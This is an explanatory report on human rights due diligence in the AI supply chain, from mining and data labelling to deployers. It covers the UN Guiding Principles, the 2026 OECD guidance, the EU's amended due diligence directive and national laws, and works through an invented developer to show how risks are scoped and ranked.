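# Human rights due diligence in the AI supply chain

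## What the AI supply chain is and what human rights due diligence asks

Human rights due diligence is the continuing process by which a company finds, prevents, tracks, reports and helps repair the harm to people that its activities and business relationships cause. The idea took its present form in the *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. The AI supply chain is everything that goes into an AI system and its use: minerals, chips, computing power, data, the model, and the organisations that put the model to work. "Upstream" means whatever feeds into a company's product, and "downstream" whatever happens after the product leaves the company.

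The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, published on 19 February 2026, is the main attempt to apply the process to the AI supply chain. The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) is an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. The UN and OECD texts set out expectations that governments have agreed on, but neither is law. Some legislatures have since written parts of the process into binding law, and many companies follow parts of it voluntarily, so a company's statement that it "conducts due diligence" means little unless one knows which of these it means.

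### The layers behind one answer

Suppose a woman on a housing allowance asks her city's benefits chatbot whether a new part-time job ends her payments. The answer is yes, which is wrong, and she stops claiming the allowance. Seven layers of work produced that answer.

The supply chain for AI servers starts with miners, who dig tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold (called "conflict minerals" because their trade has financed armed groups) and other minerals such as lithium. At the worst sites, miners' right to freedom from forced labour is at stake. Smelters melt ore from many mines into metal, and nobody can then tell by looking at a bar where it came from. Furnace workers have a right to safe and healthy working conditions. Research on AI's physical footprint long concentrated on data centres, but that is changing. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes work by the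 scholar Lehuedé, who connects data centres with lithium extraction and finds that the communities around both negotiate with the industry in many similar ways.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) names the main companies in the layers from chips onward. Nvidia and AMD design processors, TSMC manufactures them, and ASML builds machines that chip plants need. Workers in these plants, and in the factories that assemble the servers, have a right to form trade unions. Compute providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud install the servers in data centres and rent out the processing power. Data centres can threaten the right to water, as in the OECD's example of one that draws heavily on a local basin already at risk.

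AI models also depend on data workers, who collect, label, rate, write and moderate the material that goes into them. Data vendors such as Scale AI or Mercor often supply their labour to AI companies. The workers' right to health is one of the rights at stake. In one of the OECD's hypothetical cases, workers who label graphic medical images report damage to their mental health, and their employer offers them no support.

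A developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI or Mistral, uses the data and the computing power to build a model. Privacy is the right most clearly at stake in this layer, because a model can reproduce personal details from its training data. The city is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own services. It chose the chatbot and decided how much to check its answers. If the chatbot makes more errors for people who write in a second language, the city is denying them equal treatment. The woman is at the end of the chain. She chose none of these companies and stands to lose her right to social security. The OECD gives a larger example, in which biased recommendations in a government welfare service cause thousands of families to lose aid.

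Cen and colleagues define the AI supply chain as a network of organisations, in which one organisation is upstream of another if it supplies inputs that materially enable the other's work on AI. They used a language model to extract relationships from public documents dated November 2022 to October 2026. After filtering, the network has 4,520 organisations and about 37,000 links (a link found in two different months counts twice). In one path through it, Scale AI has labelled data for OpenAI, and IBM rents OpenAI's models when its clients' applications need a larger model. A bank that hires IBM may therefore be four contracts away from the person who labelled the data, and may not know which vendor paid them. Other paths loop back, because users' data goes into later models and, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), the outputs of one AI system increasingly serve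 as inputs or training data for another.

The dataset seems reliable for the links it covers. Of the 50 links Cen and colleagues checked by hand, 45 matched the source on every point, four had sources that nobody could check, and one had the wrong status. But the dataset is a weak guide to mines, smelters and small data vendors, because the team started from 36 large model providers and searched in English from San Francisco. It also maps organisations, not individuals, so a company using it for due diligence would still have to find out who works at each point in the supply chain and who lives nearby.

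Some scholars prefer the term "value chain". Attard-Frost and Widder (2023) argue in *The Ethics of AI Value Chains* that "supply chain" suggests goods moving one way, from producer to consumer. In their view, the term therefore leaves out the money and knowledge that flow back upstream, and the energy, water and minerals that AI systems consume. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) adds that value chain analysis better reveals the labour involved. The OECD also uses "value chain". Cen and colleagues keep "supply chain" but define it as a network with loops, which answers much of the objection.

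### The UN Guiding Principles

John Ruggie, the UN Secretary-General's Special Representative on business and human rights, drafted the Guiding Principles around three pillars:

- States have a duty to protect people against human rights abuse by third parties, including companies (Principle 1).
- Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights: they should avoid infringing them and should address any harm in which they have a part (Principle 11).
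- States must make sure that people who suffer such abuse have access to an effective remedy, through courts or by other means (Principle 25).

The Guiding Principles deliberately give states a "duty" and companies a "responsibility". The duty restates what human rights law already requires of states. The responsibility is a standard of expected conduct that applies wherever a company operates, including places where local law is weak, and good works elsewhere do not offset a failure to meet it. The General Principles state that nothing in the text creates new obligations in international law, and the commentary to Principle 12 distinguishes the responsibility from legal liability, which national law mostly defines. States did not sign or ratify the Guiding Principles as they would a treaty, so a court can act against a company that ignores them only if some other law gives it grounds. The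 commentary to Principle 17 also cautions companies not to assume that due diligence will by itself absolve them from liability.

Both pillars apply to the benefits chatbot. The city is a public body, so the state's human rights obligations cover how it treats the woman. Under Principle 5, a state keeps those obligations when it contracts out a service. The developer, the compute provider and the data vendor have the corporate responsibility to respect human rights.

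Principles 17 to 21 describe the due diligence process. Under Principle 17, a company should assess actual and potential harm, act on what it finds, track the results and communicate them. It should cover harm that it causes, harm to which it contributes, and harm directly linked to its operations, products or services through a business relationship. Which of these applies later determines how much the company should do. A small company can use simpler methods than a large one, unless the harm it risks is severe. A company with too many suppliers or customers to examine should identify the areas of greatest risk and begin there. Due diligence is ongoing because operations and their surroundings change. It should also begin early, before contracts are signed, when it is much easier to agree on a fair rate for data workers.

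Under Principle 18 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a company should identify "the specific impacts on specific people", which a general statement about AI ethics cannot do. It should consult the people it might harm, allowing for language and other barriers. If it cannot consult them directly, it should turn to independent experts or human rights defenders. It should repeat the assessment periodically, as well as before a new activity or business relationship, before a major decision such as a product launch, and when conditions change. This schedule is demanding for a developer that releases several models a year.

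Under Principle 19, a company should act on its findings, which requires giving responsibility to someone at the right level and budgeting for a response. It should stop any harm it causes. If a business partner causes the harm, the company should use its leverage, meaning its ability to change the partner's conduct. If it has too little leverage, it should try to gain more, for instance by offering training or joining with other companies. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing the harm that leaving might do. This decision is hardest when the partner is "crucial", meaning that it supplies something essential for which there is no reasonable alternative. Buyers of advanced chips often depend on such partners. A company that stays should be able to show its continuing efforts to reduce the harm and be ready to accept the reputational, financial or legal consequences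 of staying. The more severe the abuse, the sooner the company needs to see change.

Under Principle 20, a company should track its response using qualitative and quantitative indicators and feedback from the people affected. Under Principle 21, it should give outsiders enough information to judge whether that response was adequate, and report formally if its operations carry a risk of severe harm. Its disclosures should not endanger the affected people.

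Human rights due diligence concerns risks to people. The commentary to Principle 17 allows a company to include it in ordinary risk management, provided it goes beyond "material risks to the company itself", because a serious harm to a person may pose little risk to the company. For example, a data worker in a country with few labour protections can't easily sue, and no customer knows her name, so her injury would rank near the bottom of a list ordered by cost to the company. It may rank near the top of a list ordered by severity, which depends on how grave a harm is, how many people it reaches and how hard it is to undo.

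The OECD calls this an "outward-facing approach to risk" and contrasts it with other frameworks. The risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, lists transferring and accepting risk as possible responses. These are sensible ways for a company to handle its own losses, but insuring itself against a lawsuit does nothing for the person who would sue.

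### The OECD's six steps and three groups

The OECD's six-step due diligence process comes from general guidance it issued in 2018 to help companies follow its Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, a set of recommendations that dates back to 1976. Its 2026 guidance applies the steps to AI and lists the provisions of other frameworks that correspond to each step. The last column below shows the OECD's own matches with the UN Guiding Principles.

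| Step | Examples from the AI guidance | UN principles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Embed | Give senior managers and the board responsibility for AI due diligence; tell suppliers and customers what the company expects | 15, 16 |
| 2. Identify | Keep a register of AI systems; flag high-risk sales for a closer look before approval | 17, 18 |
| 3. Act | Stop activities that cause harm; write expectations into contracts; restrict or suspend a system | 19 |
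| 4. Track | Reassess business partners periodically; look for harm that earlier rounds missed | 20 |
| 5. Communicate | Publish the significant risks found and the criteria for ranking them | 21 |
| 6. Remedy | Compensate, apologise, provide medical care, or terminate the system | 22, 29, 30, 31 |

The OECD expects companies to work on the steps at the same time and to keep returning to them. Its guidance also covers more than the UN text, adding environmental damage, corruption and consumer interests to human rights.

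The OECD sorts companies into three groups by what they do. Group 1 supplies inputs: data and labelling, code, evaluation methods, capital, cloud computing and hardware. Group 2 designs, builds, deploys and operates AI systems. Group 3 uses them, and can include any business, such as a bank or a manufacturer. A company can belong to several groups, as a cloud provider that trains its own models does. The OECD uses "deploying" to mean making a system available for use, whereas the EU's AI Act uses "deployer" for an organisation that uses a system, which the OECD would place in Group 3. The city above is a deployer in the AI Act's sense.

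The guidance is voluntary. According to the OECD, all its member countries, 17 partner governments and the EU back it, but those governments have committed only to promoting the standards. The OECD warns companies not to rely on the text as a blueprint for complying with due diligence laws.

The OECD acknowledges that most of its examples concern Group 2. For the first scan for risks, Group 2 gets six recommendations, one of them with seven parts. Group 1 gets two, both about finding out which of its customers develop AI and what they are building. A data vendor that followed only those two would study its customers' products but not the risks to its own labellers. The OECD does expect companies in Groups 1 and 3 to address harm from their own operations, and many of its recommendations on policies, tracking and remedy apply to all groups, but a vendor has to work out most of the detail for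 itself.

The guidance also doesn't cover the first layers of the chain. Semiconductor makers belong to Group 1, but the OECD leaves the supply chains behind the hardware, including mining and component manufacturing, to separate guidance on minerals and on electronics. In *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), Petterson calls the text the only government-backed framework that addresses the entire AI value chain. This slightly overstates its scope, since a company that wants to cover the whole chain needs at least two OECD documents.

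### The dispute over a "risk-agnostic" text

OECD Watch, which represents civil society groups before the OECD committee in charge of the Guidelines, considers the AI guidance useful but disappointing. Its main complaint is that the guidance does not list and illustrate the range of harm that AI does to human rights, workers, the environment and competition. The Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD (TUAC) had objected on the day of publication, in *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*. It argued that unions could have used concrete recommendations on specific risks to find where a company's practice fell short. Without them, it wrote, the text is "little more than a collection of broadly available information".

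The OECD says it took a "risk-agnostic approach to remain evergreen" because understanding of AI's risks keeps changing, the lists in other frameworks overlap and none is complete, and each company should identify its priorities from its own circumstances. This reasoning has some merit. A list from 2020 would probably have missed chatbots that recommend self-harm, which the guidance now includes as an example.

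The argument that lists go out of date is much weaker upstream, where low pay for labellers and pressure on local water will remain problems. The OECD also included one list itself, a box of high-risk uses drawn from the EU's AI Act and a G7 code of conduct, which runs from hiring and credit scoring to policing and asylum decisions. Every entry is a use of AI, so the list leaves out the people who mine minerals, assemble hardware or label data. TUAC overstates its case in places. It faults the OECD for not acknowledging that employers use AI to undermine freedom of association, but one of the guidance's worked scenarios is about a company that sells surveillance software to an employer, which then uses it to dismiss suspected union organisers.

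OECD Watch's other major criticism is that the OECD says too little about governments using AI, and about repressive regimes possibly misusing it. The OECD's examples include police forces, border agencies and welfare offices, and it advises companies to consider staying out of, or leaving, places where they cannot respect human rights. But it addresses all this advice to enterprises. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights addressed part of this gap in a 2025 report on how the Guiding Principles apply when states, and businesses that do not develop AI, buy and use it. The city with the benefits chatbot does what a Group 3 company does but is not a company, so it would find more that applies to it in that report than in the OECD's text.

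## Which laws bind which companies

No regulator can fine a company merely for ignoring the UN or OECD texts, so its legal duties come from the laws of the countries where it operates. Those duties usually depend on where the company is based or sells, how large it is, whether the law covers services or only goods, and how far up and down the supply chain the law reaches. The distinction between goods and services matters more for AI than for most industries, because a law written for goods such as shoes and coffee may not apply to a company that rents out a model over the internet.

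*Human Rights in the AI Supply Chain* (Johnston 2025, Stanford Technology Law Review) surveys more than a dozen enacted and proposed laws and checks whether several of them apply to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnston wrote it before the EU raised its thresholds in 2026, so some of his answers are out of date.

### The EU directive after the 2026 cuts

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD), is the widest of these laws. It dates from June 2024, and *Directive (EU) 2026/470 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) narrowed it in February 2026. A directive instructs member states to pass laws and does not bind companies by itself. Each state must adopt its law by 26 July 2028 and apply it from 26 July 2029. Companies must publish annual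 statements for financial years that begin in 2030 or later. As of December 2026, no company has a duty under the CSDDD, so a company that claims to comply is describing its preparations.

The size test depends on where a company has its legal home:

- An EU company qualifies if it has more than 5,000 employees on average and a net worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion.
- A non-EU company qualifies if it has a net turnover above €1.5 billion in the EU. Its staff numbers do not matter.

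Either kind of company has to meet its test in two consecutive years. The parent of a group also qualifies if the group as a whole does, so a business cannot avoid the directive by splitting into small subsidiaries. A separate rule for franchise and licensing networks should not cover ordinary model licences, because it applies only where the licensees share a common identity and uniform business methods. The directive applies only to companies, in legal forms such as limited companies and certain partnerships, so the city with the benefits chatbot falls outside it however many people it employs.

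Lawmakers have raised the thresholds twice. According to *EU Directive on Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence (CSDDD)* (2024), the Commission's 2022 proposal set the main threshold at 500 employees and €150 million, and the 2024 text raised it to 1,000 employees and €450 million. The European Commission's July 2024 Q&A, *Directive on Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence*, estimated that the 2024 version would cover about 6,000 EU companies and 900 others. Companies above 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion were to start in July 2027, and smaller ones over the following two years. A 2025 amendment delayed the first start date by a year. The 2026 amendment gave the largest companies another year and removed all others from the directive's scope.

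The European Commission left the employee threshold out for non-EU companies because regulators would struggle to check their staff numbers. It also pointed out that the turnover test is narrower for these companies, since only their EU sales count. The result is odd for AI developers, which can earn a great deal with few employees. A European developer with 2,000 staff and €2 billion in turnover would be exempt, while an American competitor with the same staff and €2 billion in EU sales would have to comply.

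American developers also have less time than the 2029 date suggests, because their EU sales in 2026 may already count. The European Union's directive counts a non-EU company's turnover in the year before the last financial year. For a company that reports by calendar year, the relevant turnover on 26 July 2029 would therefore be from 2027 and, because of the two-year rule, probably 2026. The recitals (introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation) in the Council of the EU's (2024) compromise text support this reading, because they require a company to have met the criteria for two consecutive years before its start date.

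### Suppliers count, but most customers do not

The directive applies to harm in a company's own operations, its subsidiaries and its "chain of activities". The European Union defines the supplier side of that chain as the "activities of a company's upstream business partners related to the production of goods" or to the services the company provides. These activities include the "design, extraction, sourcing, manufacture, transport, storage and supply of raw materials", products and parts, and the "development of the product or the service".

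Johnston stresses that the definition mentions services, since some older laws refer only to goods, and concludes that a qualifying AI company must examine both its hardware and its software suppliers. The 2026 changes did not alter this definition, so that conclusion still holds. For a developer, the upstream chain would include mines, chip plants, data centres and data vendors. Indirect partners count too, so a bank's duty does not end merely because other companies stand between it and the person who labelled its chatbot's data.

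Le Goff (2025), in *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI*, agrees that the directive could make AI companies check the environmental practices of data centre operators and hardware makers. But he objects that it does not specifically address AI's own environmental problems, such as the energy used to train large models. This is a fair criticism of the environmental rules, but the human rights rules depend less on such detail. Under the European Commission's answers, for instance, excessive water consumption counts if it impairs human rights, so a data centre that drains a local basin could qualify.

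The customer side of the chain is much shorter. It includes only the "distribution, transport and storage of a product of that company", and only where a partner does this work "for the company or on behalf of the company". A shop that sells phones for a phone maker could fall within it, but a person or organisation that uses the product does not, because use is not on the list. This half of the definition also deliberately omits services. According to the recitals from the Council of the EU, the chain should not include what downstream partners do in connection with a company's services.

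Most AI companies sell services. If a bank uses a rented model to turn down loan applicants unfairly, or a police force runs an abusive surveillance system on rented servers, that conduct is outside the chain of activities of the model's developer or the compute provider. Even for physical products and software, the definition excludes the distribution, transport and storage of an item once a government has authorised its export under export controls. According to the Council's recitals, those controls cover cyber-surveillance software and are the right tool for that risk.

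Campaigners saw this gap during the negotiations. FIDH, the International Federation for Human Rights, objected that the Council's position left out downstream services and that neither the Council nor the Parliament explicitly mentioned product use. A call published by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre (BHRRC) argued that many of the technology sector's most severe risks lie downstream. The voluntary standards go further than the EU did. The Danish Institute for Human Rights' *Downstream due diligence helps companies stay on top* explains that a company's responsibility to respect human rights covers who its customers are and how they use what it sells.

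The directive still covers some harm from use, however, because a developer must examine its own operations. The European Commission says that companies must identify harm from the use of their products or services where it is linked to those operations, and must change the design if necessary. If the developer of the benefits chatbot releases its model knowing that it makes more mistakes with people who write in a second language, the harm arises partly from the developer's own decision. But if the model works as described and the city connects it to outdated benefit rules, the mistake is the city's, and the developer probably has no duty under the CSDDD to look for it.

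This reading is plausible but untested, and the Commission's answers are not binding. The reading has some support in the legal text, because the definition of stakeholders, which the EU rewrote in 2026, still includes people whom a company's "products, services and operations" could directly affect. But that definition mainly determines whom a company consults and does not extend the chain of activities. The safest conclusion is that a developer must examine how it designs, tests and sells a model, but need not monitor what each customer does with it. The EU AI Act places separate duties on developers and deployers.

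### Looking past the direct supplier

The duty to look beyond direct suppliers matters because, as the European Commission observed in 2024, companies that act voluntarily often stop at the first tier, while harm typically occurs beyond it. The 2026 amendment kept the duty but changed how companies carry it out.

A company now begins with a scoping exercise, using only reasonably available information to identify the general areas across its whole chain where harm is most likely and most severe. According to the recitals of the European Union's amending directive, this limit generally rules out sending questions to business partners at that stage. The company then assesses those areas in depth. Here it may question partners, but only where it needs the information, and it may question a partner with fewer than 5,000 employees only if it cannot reasonably get the information another way. If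 several areas are equally risky, it may start with those that involve direct partners.

For data work, the effect depends on how much is already public. Johnston cites press reports from 2023 that OpenAI used low-paid workers in Kenya to process violent text. Because those reports are public, a developer could hardly claim that its scoping exercise found nothing about data labelling, even if the labellers work for a subcontractor. The limit on questioning small partners during the in-depth assessment should also matter little. A vendor with 300 employees rarely publishes its pay rates or its subcontractors' names, so a developer usually has no other way to learn them and is allowed to ask.

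The main loss concerns harm that nobody has yet reported. A scoping exercise that relies on available information may miss workers whom no journalist, union or researcher has looked at, and the company would then have no obligation to ask about them. According to the recitals, a company that took appropriate measures and still missed a harm has complied and faces no penalty. It also faces no penalty merely for leaving a less significant harm until later, provided it has ranked the harms properly.

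The amendment loosened several other duties:

- A company must reassess its measures at least every five years, or sooner after a significant change or if it has reason to think that they no longer work. The directive does not define a significant change, and a new generation of models or a switch of data vendor might be one.
- If all else fails with a harmful supplier, the company's last resort is to suspend the relationship. The 2024 version could also require it to end the relationship.
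- Fines cannot exceed 3% of net worldwide turnover. The European Commission, in its current summary, describes this as the maximum for the most serious violations.

The Commission must issue its main guidelines by 26 July 2027, and these could settle some of the uncertainty about AI services. It must also report by 26 July 2031 on whether to return to the thresholds of 1,000 employees and €450 million, and whether high-risk sectors need their own approach. The amendment does not name any such sector.

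### National laws that already apply

Until 2029, any binding duty comes from national or state law. The German, Norwegian, Australian and Californian thresholds below come from Johnston's account. The French and Canadian thresholds come from the statutes, and the British one from 2015 regulations under that country's act.

| Law | Which companies | Services? | What the duty covers |
|---|---|---|---|
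| Germany: Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (2021) | Head office or branch in Germany and at least 1,000 employees there | Yes | Own operations and direct suppliers; indirect suppliers once there are concrete signs of abuse |
| France: duty of vigilance law (2017) | French companies with 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, counting subsidiaries | Yes | Subsidiaries, and suppliers and subcontractors with an established business relationship |
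| Norway: Transparency Act (in force since 2022) | Resident or liable to tax in Norway, and two of: revenue above NOK 70 million, balance sheet above NOK 35 million, 50 full-time staff | Yes | Supply chain and business partners, following the OECD Guidelines |
| UK: Modern Slavery Act (2015) | Business in the UK and turnover of at least £36 million | Yes | Annual statement on slavery and trafficking |
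| Australia: Modern Slavery Act (2018) | Australian companies, or foreign ones operating there, with revenue of about A$100 million or more | Yes | Annual statement on slavery risks and the response |
| Canada: forced and child labour act (2023) | A link to Canada, and two of: assets of C$20 million, revenue of C$40 million, 250 employees | Goods only | Annual report on forced and child labour |
| California: Transparency in Supply Chains Act (2010) | Retailers and manufacturers doing business in the state with worldwide receipts above $100 million | Goods only | Disclosure about slavery in the direct supply chain |

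The German, French and Norwegian laws require companies to carry out due diligence. The others mainly require companies to publish something, and a company can satisfy the British act by stating that it has taken no steps. These other laws cover only forms of forced labour, trafficking or child labour, so a developer could report fully under all of them without mentioning a labeller's trauma, unless the conditions amounted to forced labour.

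Johnston notes that under Norway's law, "any person" can send a covered company a written request for information about its due diligence. A union or researcher can therefore ask how a company deals with risks to the data workers in its supply chain.

The limit to goods is clearest in California, where the act applies to a "retail seller and manufacturer" and to the "direct supply chain for tangible goods offered for sale". Johnston rejects the argument that selling access to a model might count as selling tangible goods. California already had hundreds of technology service companies when legislators passed the act in 2010, but neither the act nor the official guidance mentions services, so his reading seems right. The Canadian act similarly applies to companies that make, sell, distribute or import goods, and US import bans on products of forced labour also concern physical goods. A developer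 that began to sell its own devices could come under these laws, but its disclosures in California would cover the devices and not the model.

Germany's law is the most likely of the seven to change. In 2025 the governing parties agreed to replace it with a law that implements the CSDDD. That September, the cabinet approved a bill that would abolish the annual reporting duty and restrict fines to serious breaches, but keep the due diligence duties.

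The 2026 amendment allows member states to adjust their existing due diligence laws, and "in particular their scope", to match the CSDDD. France and Germany could therefore raise their thresholds, although nothing obliges them to. Member states cannot add to the EU rules on how a company identifies, ranks and addresses harm, except through laws on specific products, services or situations. Under the amending directive's recitals, a general due diligence law for a whole sector would not qualify for this exception. A national law on content moderation work might therefore be possible, but one on the AI industry as a whole probably would not.

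In much of the AI supply chain, no comparable law exists. The United States has no comprehensive federal law of this kind. Its government's 2024 plan said that businesses should carry out human rights due diligence, but the plan was not enforceable. Japan has voluntary guidelines. A South Korean bill lapsed in May 2024. Johnston reported that, as of August 2025, Thailand was about to introduce a binding law.

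### Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and a data vendor

Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, pass every relevant size test by a wide margin. Both will come under the CSDDD in 2029. Alphabet reported $102 billion in revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa in its annual report of February 2025, and less than 2% of that would exceed the directive's €1.5 billion threshold. Johnston also concluded, under the old threshold, that the directive would cover both companies. The German act as it stood in 2025 applies to them too, since Google reported more than 2,500 employees in Germany in 2021 and Microsoft about 3,000 in 2023. Both have offices in Norway, which brings them under the Transparency Act. Microsoft's supply chain statement covers the German, Norwegian, Australian, British and Canadian laws. The Californian act applies to both companies, but only to the devices they sell.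 The French law would apply only if one of their French subsidiaries were large enough by itself.

The CSDDD is less certain to cover OpenAI now that its revenue threshold is higher. Johnston relied on press reports that OpenAI's annual revenue rate was $10 billion in June 2025. At an exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro, OpenAI would have passed the old threshold if about 5% of that came from the EU, which is very likely. The new threshold would require about 17%, which is possible but far from certain. But revenue in 2026 and 2027 will probably decide the matter, and OpenAI's was growing fast, up from an annual rate of $5.5 billion six months earlier. OpenAI will probably qualify by 2029.

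The national laws depend more on physical presence. Johnston found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic met the German or the Norwegian test in 2025. OpenAI had only just announced its first German office, and neither company had the fixed place of business that Norwegian tax rules require. Johnston suggests that Germany could add a threshold based on turnover or number of users. That would work better for AI developers than counting employees, since a developer can have millions of users in a country and hardly any staff there. Until then, OpenAI is mainly exposed to the British and Australian acts, because it sells services in both countries and its revenue is far above both acts' thresholds. The Canadian and Californian acts do not apply to it if it sells only services.

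The same national analysis applies to Anthropic, but its position under the CSDDD depends more on a forecast. Johnston cites a projection of up to $34.5 billion in revenue for 2027. If that proves right, Anthropic would need only about 5% of its sales to come from the EU to meet the turnover threshold, but one such year would not be enough because of the two-year rule. Regional figures in newer accounts may overstate EU turnover, because American companies often report one total for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, which includes Britain, Switzerland and the Gulf states.

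A very large data vendor can fall outside these laws. For example, an American vendor might recruit 100,000 freelance labellers in Kenya, India and the Philippines and sell their work to developers in San Francisco. If its EU turnover is close to zero, the CSDDD doesn't apply to it, and the British act applies only if it does business in the UK. The labellers are the people at risk, but their location doesn't affect whether either law applies. For a vendor based in the EU, the type of contract also matters. The CSDDD counts agency workers and other non-standard workers towards its 5,000-employee threshold only if they meet the EU Court of Justice's criteria for a worker, so an EU vendor that relies on genuine freelancers could stay below the threshold.

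Teleperformance, a Paris-based outsourcing group that moderates content for technology companies, employs several hundred thousand people worldwide. The French duty of vigilance law already applies to it, and the CSDDD should apply later. Two labellers who do the same job may therefore have very different legal protection because one works for a French group and the other for an American platform.

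### The indirect route through customers

Johnston proposes an indirect route for companies that no law covers directly. When a covered company uses an AI service in its business, the AI company becomes one of its suppliers, and the covered company must include it in its due diligence. His examples are two German companies: Allianz, an insurer that gives its employees a customised version of ChatGPT for their daily work, and Volkswagen, which has built ChatGPT into its cars. Because both companies meet the German law's test for coverage, their due diligence would have to include OpenAI even if OpenAI does not meet that test itself.

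The CSDDD could reach further along the chain of contracts. In the example of the bank that hires IBM, which rents OpenAI's models, OpenAI would be an indirect partner of the bank, and the vendor that labelled OpenAI's data could be one too. The directive doesn't limit the number of contracts between a company and an indirect partner.

Whether the route works depends first on how the customer uses the AI. The German act covers the steps "necessary" to produce a company's products or provide its services, and the CSDDD covers upstream activities "related to" them. Volkswagen's case looks straightforward because ChatGPT is part of the car. Allianz uses ChatGPT as an office tool. Johnston thinks a court would probably find it necessary, because Allianz itself says that the tool significantly raises productivity. This is debatable because a tool can save time without being necessary, and Allianz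 sold insurance before it had ChatGPT. Johnston is more confident that the CSDDD would cover such uses. Its looser wording supports this view, but his word "certainly" is too strong for uses such as drafting emails.

Risk ranking is a more serious obstacle. A carmaker also buys steel, rubber, leather and battery minerals, some of which come from places with forced labour or deadly working conditions. If it ranks its risks honestly, a chatbot supplier may come near the bottom, and the CSDDD protects the carmaker from penalties for dealing with the more severe risks first. Under the German act, a company also doesn't have to examine indirect suppliers unless it has concrete signs of abuse. A buyer could therefore have a legal duty and still take no action on data workers for years.

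Even a willing buyer has limited leverage over a developer, which has many other customers and may not much care if one threatens to leave. The buyer may also struggle to learn who the developer's vendors are. According to the recitals from the Council of the EU, business partners can withhold trade secrets, but this does not excuse them from identifying direct and indirect partners where due diligence requires it. A developer with fewer than 5,000 employees could still object that the buyer should look for the information elsewhere first. Johnston considers it possible but improbable that AI companies would stop selling to businesses to avoid such scrutiny, and the revenue at stake supports his judgement.

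The indirect route is therefore most promising where the covered customer is also a technology company with large AI contracts. Microsoft builds OpenAI's models into its own products, so they are hardly a minor purchase, and it has more influence over OpenAI than an insurer does. A city that buys a chatbot has no due diligence duty under the CSDDD, but the European Commission notes that public authorities may consider a bidder's compliance with the directive when awarding contracts. From 2029, the city could use this to favour a developer that has examined its data vendors.

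## Finding the risks, ranking them and deciding who must act

Suppose the benefits chatbot comes from Larkfield, an invented company with 400 employees. Larkfield sells the chatbot to cities and a CV-sorting tool to employers, across eight countries. It rents computing power from one large provider and buys labelled data from two vendors. It is far too small for the CSDDD to apply, so it works from the UN and OECD texts and must first find out whom it might harm.

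### From a broad scan to a short list

Larkfield starts with scoping, a quick review of its products, the countries it works in and its kinds of partner. The OECD suggests that developers start with desk research and their own incident reports, then add outside sources such as unions, court cases and public databases of AI incidents. It also lists factors that tend to signal risk, including what the system does, who uses it, who labelled its data, what the country is like, whether the system works, how people could misuse it and how it interacts with other AI systems.

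In Larkfield's case, the CV-sorting tool stands out because it affects access to work. One data vendor does because its labellers read violent text in a country with weak labour law, and the compute provider does because it runs Larkfield's models in a data centre in a dry region.

The OECD's text has no general list of harms, which was OECD Watch's main complaint, but the UN offers a usable checklist. The United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), an official guide to interpreting the Guiding Principles, has an annex that lists the rights in the main UN human rights texts and in the core conventions of the International Labour Organization (ILO). Larkfield could go through this list once for each group of people it affects: its own staff, the labellers, the data centre's neighbours, benefit claimants and job applicants. The annex needs one addition, the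 right to a safe and healthy working environment, which the ILO added to its fundamental rights in 2022.

When scoping, Larkfield needs to assess only whether a partner might harm people while acting in connection with Larkfield's own operations, products or services. A vendor's past record is relevant evidence, but Larkfield does not need to assess the vendor's work for unrelated clients. The United Nations warns that not knowing about an abuse is a weak defence if a company should reasonably have discovered it.

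A company with many AI systems can't study each one closely, so the OECD proposes a questionnaire for every new system and further study of any that shows signs of high risk. One answer that points to a serious risk should be enough to trigger that study. If Larkfield instead added up points across ten questions, its chatbot might pass with a low total, even though many of its users are poor and some are in distress. The OECD's questionnaire covers only AI systems, so Larkfield would need another for its suppliers, asking, for instance, whether workers see disturbing material and whether they are employees or freelancers.

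### Studying the serious cases

The in-depth assessment covers only what the scan and the questionnaires have flagged. For its own chatbot, Larkfield would review test results, look at how city staff use its answers and consult experts outside the team that built it. For a data vendor, it would use evidence such as health and safety inspections, audits and union reports.

The OECD also tells customers to ask a high-risk AI developer which risks it has found, how it ranked them, what it is doing about them and by when, how it tracks the results, and whether it has helped to repair any harm. The city could ask Larkfield these questions. If a partner does not answer, a company can rely on academic studies or reports by campaign groups while it keeps pressing for an answer.

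Documents rarely show how a harm feels to the people who suffer it, which is one reason to consult those people. In a UN example, a company damages unfarmed land that belongs to an indigenous community. The company sees a minor loss of property that money can repair, while the community sees damage to its culture and beliefs. Consultation can change the ranking of risks as well as the response. Larkfield might assume its labellers need a counselling hotline, then learn from them that the daily quota leaves no time to recover between violent texts. The labellers are unlikely to say this in front of their supervisor. Where people distrust the company, the UN suggests bringing in a neutral person they trust.

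The OECD accepts that a company with hundreds of AI systems cannot consult people about each one. Such a company may consult more generally, apply the lessons to its products, and keep product-specific consultation for high-risk cases. General consultation is reasonable for a tool that sorts invoices, but this approach would also let a company hold one yearly forum with well-known campaign groups and call that consultation. Readers of the company's reports should therefore check whether it spoke to the people affected by its high-risk products, or to their representatives.

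### Ranking the risks

Companies that can't deal with every harm at once have to rank them by severity and likelihood. The UN and the OECD divide severity into scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and irremediability, and a harm can be severe because of just one of these. Money can remedy a harm only as far as it restores what people lost, so it can make up for unpaid wages but not for a death. The OECD's examples of likely harm include a chatbot that 20% of users say has shown them violent content.

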